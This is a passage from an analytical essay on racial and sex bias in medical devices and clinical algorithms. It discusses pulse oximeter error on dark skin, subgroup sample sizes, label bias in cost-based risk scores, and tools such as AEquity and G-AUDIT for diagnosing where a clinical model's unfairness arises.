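An oximeter that reads too high shows a normal-looking number, so staff have no reason to suspect it unless they also have a blood test or a visibly ill patient. Most of the 1,398 reports described the fault only as an incorrect measurement, but of those that gave a direction, 49 concerned low readings and 19 concerned high ones. Even if every report had included the patient's race, reviewers would still have needed to know how many Black and white patients had used the devices without a report before they could tell whether five reports was a lot or very few.

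Complaints are better at revealing failures that people can see, such as a blank screen. To detect falsely reassuring readings, someone has to compare the device's readings with accurate measurements and then compare the errors across groups.

### How many patients a comparison needs

The information threshold for the oximeter's average error was a few hundred people. Studies of yes-or-no results usually need more, because only some of the patients count toward each estimate. Walston and colleagues calculated the number needed for software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points for each sex, a study needs about 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. One dataset, in which only 10% of patients had the disease, would have needed about 2,800 people but had 1,232. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets in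 the review may be too small to analyze by sex, even though men and women are the easiest groups to recruit in large numbers.

The standard is also lenient. A study that meets it can give a reasonably precise figure for each sex but still miss a difference between them. If the true sensitivity were 90% in men and 85% in women, a study with 139 patients of each sex would have only about a 24% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 680 patients of each sex, which would mean testing more than 13,000 people. The undetected treatment gap in the synthetic oximeter data is another example of this problem.

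One reply is that small studies can be pooled. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, a systematic review, pooled 14 studies with 3,510 participants. It estimated that hospital oximeters read 1.52 percentage points too high on average in people the studies described as Black or African American (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.09). The reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty, but few of the original studies could have produced such an estimate alone. But pooling works only if each study reports results by group, and Walston and colleagues found too few radiology software studies that did so to pool their results.

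A stronger objection is that some errors are large enough to detect in a small study. If the readings vary as much as before, detecting a three-point gap takes about 16 people in each group, compared with 141 for a one-point gap.

### Thirty years with a published error

Early evidence on the oximeter came from similarly small groups. In 1990, Jubran and Tobin reported on patients on mechanical ventilators at two American institutions. According to *Update on the management of acute respiratory failure using non-invasive ventilation*, 29 of the patients were Black and 25 were white.

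Tobin and Jubran (2022), in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, revisit their earlier study of how to set a ventilator. The average oximeter error and the standard deviation of that error were each about 2 points in white patients and above 3 in Black patients. When staff aimed for an oximeter reading of 92%, arterial oxygen pressure was at a safe level in 91.7% of white patients but in only half of Black patients.

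The next well-known study, Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus's *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (2005), tested three oximeters in a laboratory on 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin, who breathed gas mixtures that lowered their oxygen in steps. At a true saturation of 60–70%, the oximeters read 3.56 points too high on dark skin and 0.37 points too high on light skin. The gap between the groups ranged from 2.35 points with the best device to 4.30 with the worst, and the error grew roughly in proportion to the fall in oxygen. The researchers could find this with 21 people because they took several readings from each and lowered saturation to where the error was greatest.

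*Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy* also describes an early comparison of two oximeters in 152 patients, in which one oximeter was less accurate on dark skin. *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007) tested 36 volunteers and found the effect named in its title. Plaisime (2023), in *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*, traces evidence of inaccurate fingertip readings back to the 1970s.

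The problem also appeared outside specialist journals on measurement. *Pulse oximetry* (Jubran, 2015), a review for intensive care doctors, listed skin pigmentation among the device's limitations, alongside poor circulation and anemia. It called a target of 92% reasonable for "Caucasian patients" and gave no target for anyone else.

Jubran and Tobin recommended in 1990 that oximeter manufacturers collect data from Black patients and use them to improve calibration. In 2021, they knew of no manufacturer that had tried to build an adjusted algorithm into its devices. They couldn't check because the algorithms are trade secrets.

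Rountree and colleagues say that laboratory studies identified the error almost as soon as oximeters came onto the market, and that a lack of accountability and transparency held back change. They also say that the consequences became widely known only when the large number of Black patients in hospital with COVID-19 provided the clinical data. If so, missing data mattered too, because nobody could see how much harm the known error was doing.

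The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation pointed out that laboratory studies had found a bias in pulse oximeters, but a smaller one than in the hospital data that Sjoding and colleagues published in 2020. Most of the studies in *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (30 of 44) found that oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation more in people with darker skin, but the overestimation was often small and its clinical importance hard to judge. Even the most striking result from 2005 could have looked harmless to a doctor, because a patient whose true saturation is 65% will get oxygen even if the oximeter shows 69%.

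However, the 1990 study was done in intensive care, not a laboratory, and it showed a consequence at the readings doctors used. The study was small, but a fall from 91.7% to 50% should have prompted a larger one.

The timing also suggests that the pandemic gave researchers a reason to compare records by race more than it supplied the missing data. The larger of the two cohorts that Sjoding and colleagues analyzed dated from 2014 and 2015, so those records had existed for about five years before the comparison.

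Convincing evidence didn't lead to quick action either. The FDA's draft guidance came more than four years after the 2020 study. Manufacturers have started to respond. Medtronic has announced FDA clearance for an oximeter processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that a new Philips sensor has a root mean square error of 1.6 points across diverse skin tones, well below the FDA's limit of 3. But that may be a pooled figure. If it is, and a quarter of the readings came from people with dark skin, the error for that group could be as high as 3.2 points, which would happen if the other readings had no error.

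A few dozen people were enough to show that oximeters can give wrong readings on dark skin. It took far more people to show how often this put patients in danger, and the question has to be answered again for each new model. Missing data hid much about this error, including its size in many individual products, but not its existence. That had been published, though nobody was required to act on it.

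### When nobody reports the results

Few publications on medical AI report subgroup results. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found explicit equity or subgroup analyses in 20 of 275 publications (7.3%). They chose the 275 from more than 43,000 records, partly by searching titles and abstracts for certain terms, and some of the 275 were reviews. The figure therefore doesn't describe all studies or products. Most publications in other surveys also left out subgroup results.

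When a subgroup result is missing, the manufacturer may still have data on plenty of patients from that group and may even have analyzed them. Walston and colleagues note that current rules don't require companies to publish the evidence they submit for approval. If the data exist but are unpublished, outsiders can't see the harm, but the remedy is disclosure, which is much cheaper than recruiting more patients.

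A missing result doesn't prove harm, either. Walston and colleagues write that little evidence exists "proving or disproving" subgroup bias in commercial medical AI. If a tool is right 95% of the time and nobody has reported its accuracy for a group that makes up 10% of cases, that accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, but this range doesn't show that the low end is likely. A hospital that treated every unreported result as a bad one would reject tools that work well for the group, and some of its patients might have no specialist to see instead.

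### When group labels arrive late

Sometimes a dataset has many patients from a group, but nobody can identify them because their race hasn't been recorded yet. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using records from more than 1,000 American primary care practices. They studied 5.3 million adults whose race or ethnicity was eventually recorded. For 73% of them it was recorded late, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days.

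Because the records had timestamps, the researchers could reconstruct what an analyst would have seen at any earlier date. They took about 1.8 million patients from the first three months of 2018 and calculated how common certain diagnoses and tests were in each racial group. They first used only the 59% of patients whose race was known when the quarter ended, then repeated the calculation as more patients' race became known. They kept the patients' health information for the quarter fixed, so any change in the results came from the added race data.

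The early results were usually too low, by 2.15 percentage points on average. Patients whose race data arrived late were older, sicker, and visited their doctors more often, so leaving them out made every group look healthier.

This could hide a difference between groups if the errors were larger for one group than for the other. The early figures for HbA1c tests, which doctors use to monitor diabetes, were 5.26 points too low for Black patients and 5.34 points too low for white patients, so the gap between them was off by less than 0.1 points. For electrocardiograms, the early figure was 5.00 points too low for Asian and Pacific Islander patients but only 1.07 points too low for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, so the gap was off by nearly 4 points.

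Errors were larger in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the first calculation showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. Three years later, a recalculation for the same quarter with more complete labels showed a difference of more than 5 points. For individual practices, 13.39% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points.

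Gosciak and colleagues also tried to fill the gaps by estimating each patient's race from name and address. The estimates were fairly good for some groups, especially Hispanic patients, but they did not significantly reduce the errors in the comparisons across all outcomes.

More than a million patients had a recorded race at the first calculation, enough to satisfy almost any threshold based on numbers alone, but they differed from the patients whose race was still missing. After three years, 99.85% of the patients had a recorded race and the average error was below 0.1 points. An analyst who went back could then find what the first assessment had missed, though this would be of limited use to a clinic trying to correct a problem that quarter. Waiting would not have helped with the roughly 900,000 patients the study left out because their race was never recorded or could not be classified.

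### Searching for failing groups without labels

Bissoto and colleagues tried to evaluate models without group labels. Their method, which they call subgroup discovery, uses an algorithm to sort patients into groups and then checks how well a model works in each.

The researchers used 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records and trained a model on 80% of them to recognize enlarged hearts. They described each remaining image using a set of numbers from CLIP, a general-purpose model that other researchers had trained on ordinary pictures and text, and the heart model's score for how likely the heart was to be enlarged. A clustering algorithm formed groups of images with similar descriptions from half of the remaining X-rays, then sorted the other half into those groups. It did not use anyone's age, sex or race. The researchers compared these groups with ones based on recorded traits,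 such as race, body weight and the angle of the X-ray.

| | Groups from recorded traits | Groups the algorithm found |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 17 | 15 |
| Images per group | 711–18,894 | 223–4,354 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |
| Accuracy | 80–94% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |

The model's performance differed much more between the groups the algorithm found than between groups based on recorded traits. Looking through the images, the researchers noticed that one of the worst-performing groups contained many patients with pacemakers. When they retrained the model to do better on that group, its accuracy on images with pacemakers, averaged over patients with and without enlarged hearts, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement is uncertain. In a separate check, the researchers added artificial marks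 to the images to create groups they knew the model would get wrong, and the algorithm found those groups.

However, the method itself produces some of the large differences. It sorts images partly by the model's score, so it tends to group high-scoring images together. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model flagged 98% of the patients with enlarged hearts and also 98% of those without. Any model, however fair, would produce this pattern, because in a group made up only of flagged patients, sensitivity is 100% and every healthy patient is a false alarm. The pacemaker group is more informative because its members share something besides their scores.

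The method is also a poor substitute for comparing patients by race. Pacific Islander was the only racial or ethnic category significantly linked to any of the groups, and it was linked to only one. Race may have made little difference to how this model worked, but the algorithm could also miss a racial gap spread across several of its groups. The results also depend on how the images are described. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, the algorithm picked out a group of older patients but no longer found one linked to body weight.

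Subgroup discovery works without subgroup labels, but it still needs enough patients from each group. The smallest group it found had 223 images, and it would probably have put a handful of people from a rare group into a larger one. It also needs a correct diagnosis for every test image, just as checking an oximeter requires arterial blood samples.

### When a gap is not unfair

Even with enough data and good labels, an evaluator can make the opposite mistake and treat a harmless difference as a harm. The heart model was less accurate for Black patients than overall, at 83% against 87%, but it missed a smaller share of their enlarged hearts, with a sensitivity of 60% against 47%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared, was lower, at 89% against 94%. It ranked patients with enlarged hearts above those without as well for Black patients as it did on average.

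Most of the difference in accuracy comes from how common the condition was. The published figures imply that about 21% of the Black patients' images showed an enlarged heart, compared with about 15% overall. This model is much better at clearing healthy patients than at catching sick ones, so its accuracy falls in any group with more disease. If it had worked on Black patients exactly as it did on average, its accuracy for them would still have been only about 84%:

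0.21 × 47% + 0.79 × 94% = 84%

Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on how common a disease is, but they do depend on what kinds of cases a group has. Suppose a model catches 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones in every group. Its sensitivity is 88% in a group where 80% of cases are severe, and 74% in a group where 40% are. This gap comes entirely from the mix of cases, so recruiting more patients from the second group would confirm it but not reduce it.

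The gap still matters because more people in the second group go undiagnosed. If the first group's cases are severe because those patients can't see a doctor until late, that delay is also unjust. But the remedy would be a model that is better at mild cases, or earlier access to care, rather than a correction for group membership.

Problems with data collection can also create or distort a gap. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) lists mistimed blood samples, the use of race in place of skin color, and inconsistent definitions of saturation as weaknesses of oximeter studies based on old hospital records.

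Some gaps between groups are due to chance. If an evaluator tests 17 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 58% chance that at least one will seem to differ when none does. Bissoto and colleagues guarded against this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. This is sensible, but it means that each comparison needs more data as the number of groups grows. With 17 comparisons, each needs nearly twice as much data for the same chance of finding a real difference.

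### The argument restated

With these exceptions built in, the argument becomes narrower:

1. A tool's overall results limit how badly it can perform for a group, but the limit offers little comfort when the group is small, and none when the test left it out.
2. If the tool's mistakes look like normal results, complaints probably won't expose them. Someone has to check the group's results against a trustworthy measure of the truth.
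3. The number of patients this takes depends on the size and type of harm. A few dozen may reveal a large measurement error, while an unequal rate of missed treatment may take thousands. The patients must also resemble the rest of their group.
4. Without such a check, nobody knows whether the tool harms the group. With one, people can find out, but they still have to work out what caused any gap and decide to act on it.

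## Which stage fails in clinical algorithms, and what repairs it

When an evaluator finds that a clinical algorithm works worse for one group, the next step is to find the cause, because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. Algorithms can fail at the same stages as the oximeter, except that representation matters in both the training records and the test records.

| Stage | Part of the algorithm | How it fails | Possible repair |
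|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Training records | The model sees too few patients from a group to learn its patterns | More training records from the group |
| Representation | Test records | Nobody can measure the model's errors in the group | More test records from the group |
| Measurement | Inputs | The same value means different things in different groups | A better instrument, or accurate measurements to correct the old one |
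| Measurement | Label | The recorded outcome departs from the one that matters, and more so in one group | Another label |
| Treatment | Cutoff | A single cutoff misses more patients in one group | Another cutoff, or a second check near it |
| Treatment | Clinician's response | Patients with the same score get different care | Changes in rules, staffing or training |

Duke-Margolis' health policy report *Preventing Bias and Inequities* (2022) lists four sources of bias that mostly fit this table. Unrepresentative data belong to representation, biased data to measurement, and the user's next steps to treatment. For example, a clinic could use a model that predicts missed appointments to offer patients a ride or to double-book their slots. With the same predictions, patients without a car would benefit from the ride but be worse off if double-booked. Careless choices in preparing data and building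 the model can cause harm at any stage. The report also mentions how developers frame the problem, which comes before there are any data.

It can be hard to tell which row a fault belongs in. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. The paper attributes this to the model's design. It is also a measurement fault, because the inputs reflect patients' contact with doctors rather than their health, so the model may work worse for patients who rarely see a doctor.

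### Good data, good predictions and good decisions

Rountree and colleagues treat data equity, prediction equity and decision equity as separate requirements. For example, a model might estimate a patient's risk of needing a ventilator from breathing rate, laboratory results, oximeter readings and measured skin tone. Its developers have plenty of records from both light-skinned and dark-skinned patients, and 100 current patients in each group will need a ventilator.

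The oximeter reads 2 points too high on dark skin, so the data are not equitable. The predictions can still be equally good if the model learns that a reading of 95% on dark skin means the same as 93% on light skin. For example, the model might flag 80 of the 100 patients in each group, with equally few false alarms. This correction works when the error is constant, but not when readings scatter more widely in one group.

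Staff see the raw oximeter reading next to the model's warning, and they call a doctor at once only if the reading is below 94%. The reading might be that low for 64 of the flagged light-skinned patients and 48 of the flagged dark-skinned ones, so the hospital has prediction equity but not decision equity.

Buying an accurate oximeter removes the fault in the data, but the predictions may still be unequal. One group may have more of an illness that gives little warning, so the model flags only 70 of that group's 100 patients. Even then, the decisions could be equally good if nurses examined everyone often enough to catch the patients the model missed.

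Rountree and colleagues define decision equity ambitiously, as "empowering all subgroups to take optimal decisions regarding their health". A hospital that explained test results only in English could fail that standard even if its staff treated everyone alike.

### Cost in place of illness

The best-known example of a bad label is health care costs used as a measure of illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the commercial algorithms that used costs to choose patients for extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because unequal access to care kept their costs down.

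If patients with the same score had been equally ill, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected instead of 17.7%. In a program with 1,000 places, 288 more would have gone to Black patients rather than white patients.

This measurement fault was also hard to spot. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. An auditor who compared predicted and actual costs in each group would have found nothing wrong, no matter how many records were available.

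Adding more information about each patient could have made things worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show this mathematically in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Their main example is policing, but the same reasoning applies to health care costs.

Suppose two patients each cost $4,000 last year. The first has good access to care, so the $4,000 covered everything that patient needed. The second needed $8,000 of care but could get only half of it. If the average patient needs $5,000 of care a year, and each patient's need moves halfway toward that average by the following year, these two will need $4,500 and $6,500 of care next year. They will cost $4,500 and $3,250, because the second patient will again get only half.

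A model that uses only last year's costs gives both patients the same score. If the developers add information about access to care, the model predicts costs more accurately but ranks the sicker patient lower. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, for models in which the extra feature enters linearly, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome whenever the feature matters to the model's predictions and, among otherwise similar patients, correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more information generally helps.

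The remedy was a different label, such as the number of active chronic conditions. But a condition appears in insurance claims only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care could still look healthier than they are.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical center. The jump to 46.5% may therefore not hold elsewhere. But the researchers describe the algorithm as typical of an approach used across the industry, and any system that uses spending to measure need risks the same error.

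### Too few examples

Sex differences in the performance of chest X-ray models are a good example of harm from sparse training data, because researchers tested the cause directly. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers*, Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) trained models on sets of X-rays with different proportions of men and women. The models did worse on whichever sex was scarce in training. Since the researchers set those proportions themselves, labels or anatomy are unlikely to explain the gap. Balancing the training data is a simple repair, because hospitals have X-rays of plenty of men and women.

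Skin cancer models are a better-known example, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review, cites a meta-analysis that compared the lighter and darker halves of the six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which reflects how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was 0.07 lower for darker skin.

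The review links this to datasets made up mostly of images of lighter skin. That explanation is plausible, but comparing finished models can't rule out others. Some lesions may stand out less on dark skin, or patients with dark skin may see a dermatologist at a different stage of the disease. In the first case, more images would help only if they contained enough detail to distinguish the lesions.

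### When the smallest group does not do worst

How well a model performs on a group does not depend only on the number of training records from that group. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) trained a model on American intensive care records to predict, from the first 48 hours of data, whether a patient would die in hospital. The model did not do worst on the smallest group.

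| Group | Share of the data | Area under the receiver operating characteristic curve | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Black | 9% | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Hispanic | 3% | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Asian | 2% | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The last column looks worst for Black patients, and for Black women the figure was only 0.36. But the precision-recall curve reflects how many of the flagged patients die, which depends on how common death is. About 9% of the Black patients died, compared with 13% overall. Suppose a model catches 60% of deaths and wrongly flags 5% of survivors. Of the patients it flags, 64% will die if the death rate is 13%, but only 54% will die if the death rate is 9%, although the model works equally well in both cases.

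This can't be the whole explanation, because the other measure doesn't depend on the death rate and was also lowest for Black patients. The model did significantly better on white patients than on Black patients. Its advantage on Hispanic patients over white patients was not significant, so the 0.97 may be due to chance. Roller and colleagues suggest that biased clinical judgments or differences in typical blood pressure might have affected the predictions for Black patients, but they did not test either idea, so the stage at fault is unknown.

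Measurement was a problem in another of their tests, of a model that sorted German emergency patients by urgency. A manual check found that about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong, so a model that matched every label would have been wrong about 30% of the time. The model also recognized only 67% of the most urgent cases when the record didn't give the patient's age, compared with 86% overall. Asking patients their age would probably close that gap, while recruiting more patients without recorded ages might not.

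It is harder to tell which stage failed in a heart failure model. In *Race, Sex, and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning Models Predicting Heart Failure*, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict heart failure within five years from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Its performance did not differ significantly between racial groups overall, but among patients aged 40 or younger it did significantly worse on Black patients than on the other groups. The gap was largest for young Black women.

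They then tried three repairs, none of which removed the gap: training on equal numbers of patients from each racial group, training a separate model for each group, and giving the model each patient's race, ethnicity, sex and age.

This is evidence against a simple shortage of Black patients as the cause, but underrepresentation could still contribute. Heart failure is uncommon in young people, so a dataset with equal numbers of Black and white patients could include very few young Black women who later developed it. The label could also be part of the problem, because a hospital's records show heart failure only if the patient comes back and gets a diagnosis.

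Separate cutoffs by race, age and sex substantially improved a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms. This repair at the treatment stage helps a hospital use the scores better, but the model remains as bad as before at identifying which young Black patients are at higher risk.

### When the advice depends on who the patient is

Researchers can test a language model, such as the ones behind chatbots, by changing a patient's stated identity while keeping the medical facts the same. Omar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, using 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. They gave nine models 32 versions of each case, one with no demographic details and 31 that mentioned traits such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation.

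The models' advice changed with how the patient was described. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They suggested advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income, and frequently suggested only basic tests, or none, for those described as low- or middle-income.

The failure appears at the treatment stage, since two patients with the same recorded condition got different recommendations. It probably starts earlier, in the models' training text. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so the figures may be out of date, but anyone can repeat the test on a new model.

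This kind of test can detect harm even without enough data on a group, because each case serves as its own comparison and researchers can write as many cases as they like. However, it measures only how a model responds to the mention of a group, not whether the model gives good advice to real members of that group, who may have different illnesses or describe them differently.

A model should sometimes give different advice to patients from different groups. For example, it should treat an oxygen saturation reading of 93% as more serious if the record shows that the patient has dark skin. Removing every demographic detail from the record would prevent some unfair differences in advice, but it would also prevent this useful one.

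### AEquity: more patients or another label

Developers would save a lot of trouble if they could tell early on whether they needed more patients or a different label. Gulamali and colleagues designed a tool for this, called AEquity. It relies on an autoencoder, a model that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. Reconstruction gets better with more examples, and it improves quickly if the records resemble one another. The tool works in five steps:

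1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group. For chest X-rays, the researchers used 512 Black and 512 white patients, about 3% of the available data.
2. Choose a possible label, such as pneumonia, and train the autoencoder on increasing numbers of one group's patients with that label. Record the reconstruction error at each sample size.
3. Fit a curve to the errors and use its bend to estimate how many patients the model needs to learn the group's pattern. The result, the AEq value, is on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of 1 means twice as many patients.
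4. Repeat this for every group and every possible label. A large difference between groups suggests that the label means different things in each, so choose the label with the smallest difference.
5. Combine the groups and calculate the value again. If it is lower than the separate values, collect more patients in equal numbers. If it is higher, the groups differ in ways that make them harder to learn together, so give priority to the group with the higher value.

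The researchers first tried AEquity on the data from Obermeyer and colleagues. Among patients with high predicted costs, the AEquity values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47, so one group needed about 39% more patients than the other. The groups did not differ significantly when the label was the number of active chronic conditions. AEquity would therefore have steered developers away from using cost as the label, with data from only 1,024 patients.

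That warning is useful, but a small difference between groups doesn't prove that a label is good, because the label could be equally wrong for everyone. AEquity also can't suggest a label that isn't already in the data, and Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining accurate new labels can be slow and expensive.

They next used it to choose training data for models that detect nine findings on chest X-rays. With one model, the gap between Black and white patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The figures below are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve before and after.

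| Finding | White patients | Black patients | Reported reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.69 | 91% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.79 | 60% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 to 0.65 | 0.64 to 0.64 | 60% |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 0.67 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.61 | 29% |

The results for atelectasis and edema are good for both Black and white patients. For consolidation, the gap between them narrowed, but the model got worse for both groups, which doesn't help Black patients. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for white patients.

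The results also depended on the model. With a larger, newer model, AEquity recommended a different mix of patients for only five of the nine findings. Compared with ordinary data collection, results for Black patients improved clearly for pneumonia (from 0.771 to 0.784) and slightly for two other findings. They got slightly worse for the remaining two, including atelectasis, which had improved a lot with the smaller model. Switching to the larger model improved results for Black patients far more than choosing the data did. Without AEquity, the larger model scored 0.846 on atelectasis in Black patients, compared with 0.69 for the smaller model with AEquity.

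For differences between men and women, AEquity attributed all nine findings to sampling and recommended balanced data. This agrees with a separate, earlier experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues that had established the cause, so it is some of the best evidence for the tool.

A third test used a national health survey of 47,261 people to predict deaths. Guided by AEquity, the researchers predicted death within five years instead of one and collected extra data on Black participants. The gap between Black and white people fell by up to 80%. But the published AEq values don't support collecting extra data on Black participants. The value was 7.0 for white participants, 6.6 for Black participants and 7.0 for both combined, and the tool's own rule gives priority to the group with the higher value. A five-year prediction may also be no use to a doctor worried about the coming year.

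### A check for shortcuts

In March 2025, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues posted a version of *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, which describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with the FDA. G-AUDIT examines a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a model on it. A shortcut is something that goes along with the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with the disease. ICT Health reported on the tool in July 2026 in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*.

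If a cancer center took most of the photographs of malignant moles in a dataset, and a general clinic took most of the photographs of harmless ones with a different camera, a model could score well on test images from that dataset just by recognizing the camera. It would then fail at a hospital that used one camera for everybody. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, said that "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction".

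G-AUDIT gives each attribute of the patients or images two scores. Utility measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Detectability measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or record. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, because a model can infer it and use it to predict the label.

Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, labeled as malignant or benign.

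| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and size of the image were the attributes most suspected of being shortcuts, probably because they reveal which clinic or camera an image came from. To test how much harm such a shortcut could do, the researchers added an artificial marker that predicted disease equally well, trained a model on the marked images, and then reversed the link between marker and disease. The area under the curve fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the marker was perfectly visible and real shortcuts rarely reverse completely.

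Skin color had a utility of zero, which means it was almost useless for predicting whether a lesion in this dataset was malignant, so a model would gain little by using it as a shortcut. The score doesn't measure whether the dataset has enough images of dark skin. A dataset with only ten such images could get the same score, and G-AUDIT would not flag the shortage.

A shortcut can affect one group more than another even if it seems unrelated to race or sex. The researchers also tested 5,201 passages from doctors' notes that experts had labeled for stigmatizing language. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty was a more likely shortcut than the patient's race or sex. But all the obstetrics and gynecology patients were female and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by sex or race.

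The tool's scores don't show which attributes a model can legitimately use. Age may score high in a cancer dataset because older people get more cancer, and a model should use that. Drenkow and colleagues therefore say that someone with medical knowledge has to interpret the scores. If the attribute is a shortcut, the remedy is to collect both kinds of cases from each clinic, which may not require changing the number of patients of each race in the data.

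### Borrowing patients from other hospitals

A hospital with few patients from a group can add records from elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested how well this works, using intensive care data from 12 American hospitals in the eICU database. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its patients and tested them on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital, 1,000 more from the same hospital, or only the patients of one racial group from another hospital.

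Adding patient data had erratic effects. At one hospital, adding data from any hospital improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients whose race the database listed as "Other". Even adding patients from the same hospital sometimes made a group's results worse.

Tan and colleagues looked for a rule developers could use to choose which hospital to borrow data from. They tried choosing the hospital with the highest share of patients from the target group, the one with the most such patients, and the one whose patients were most similar to those at the original hospital. To measure similarity, they trained a separate model to tell the two hospitals' patients apart, expecting it to be less accurate when the patients were more alike. None of the three rules reliably predicted an improvement.

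Their explanation involves what they call mean discrepancy, the difference between how often a model predicts an outcome in a group and how often it really happens. Suppose 20 of 100 patients in a group have the outcome and the model predicts it for 30. At least ten predictions must be wrong, so accuracy can't be above 90%. In general,

accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

If the outcome is more common at the other hospital, adding its patients can make the model overpredict that outcome at the original hospital. Extra patients from the target group can therefore do harm if they come from a place where that group is sicker, or where doctors treat or record the condition differently.

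In the experiments, accuracy tended to rise when mean discrepancy fell. This is partly arithmetic, since an excess of false alarms or of missed cases worsens both measures. But a low discrepancy doesn't guarantee good predictions. If the model flagged exactly 20 of the 100 patients but chose the wrong 20, the discrepancy would be zero and the accuracy only 60%.

The researchers also tried recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's risk estimates so that, for example, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. They fitted the adjustment on data from 200 extra patients. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding data from the best, middling and worst choice of hospital.

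| | Data only | Data and recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients, best choice | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| Black patients, median | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Black patients, worst choice | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| "Other" patients, best choice | +6.1 | +8.7 |
| "Other" patients, median | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| "Other" patients, worst choice | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White patients, best choice | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| White patients, median | +0.7 | +2.2 |
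| White patients, worst choice | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the combination generally works best and also improves the worst cases, but their averages show this only for white patients. For Black patients, recalibration helped with a middling choice of hospital but not with the best or worst. For "Other" patients, it improved results with the best choice but made them much worse with the worst.

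A likely reason is that recalibration, as described, fits one adjustment for everybody. If a group makes up 5% of the 200 patients, it contributes only ten, and the adjustment will mostly suit the majority. Fitting a separate adjustment for each group could work better but would require more patients from the small groups.

They also argue that choosing good data matters more than recalibrating. But they compared borrowing data from the best hospital without recalibration to borrowing from the worst hospital with it, and we can learn little from this about recalibration itself. A developer also can't identify the best hospital without testing on enough patients from the group at the original hospital, and developers borrow data because they have too few of those patients.

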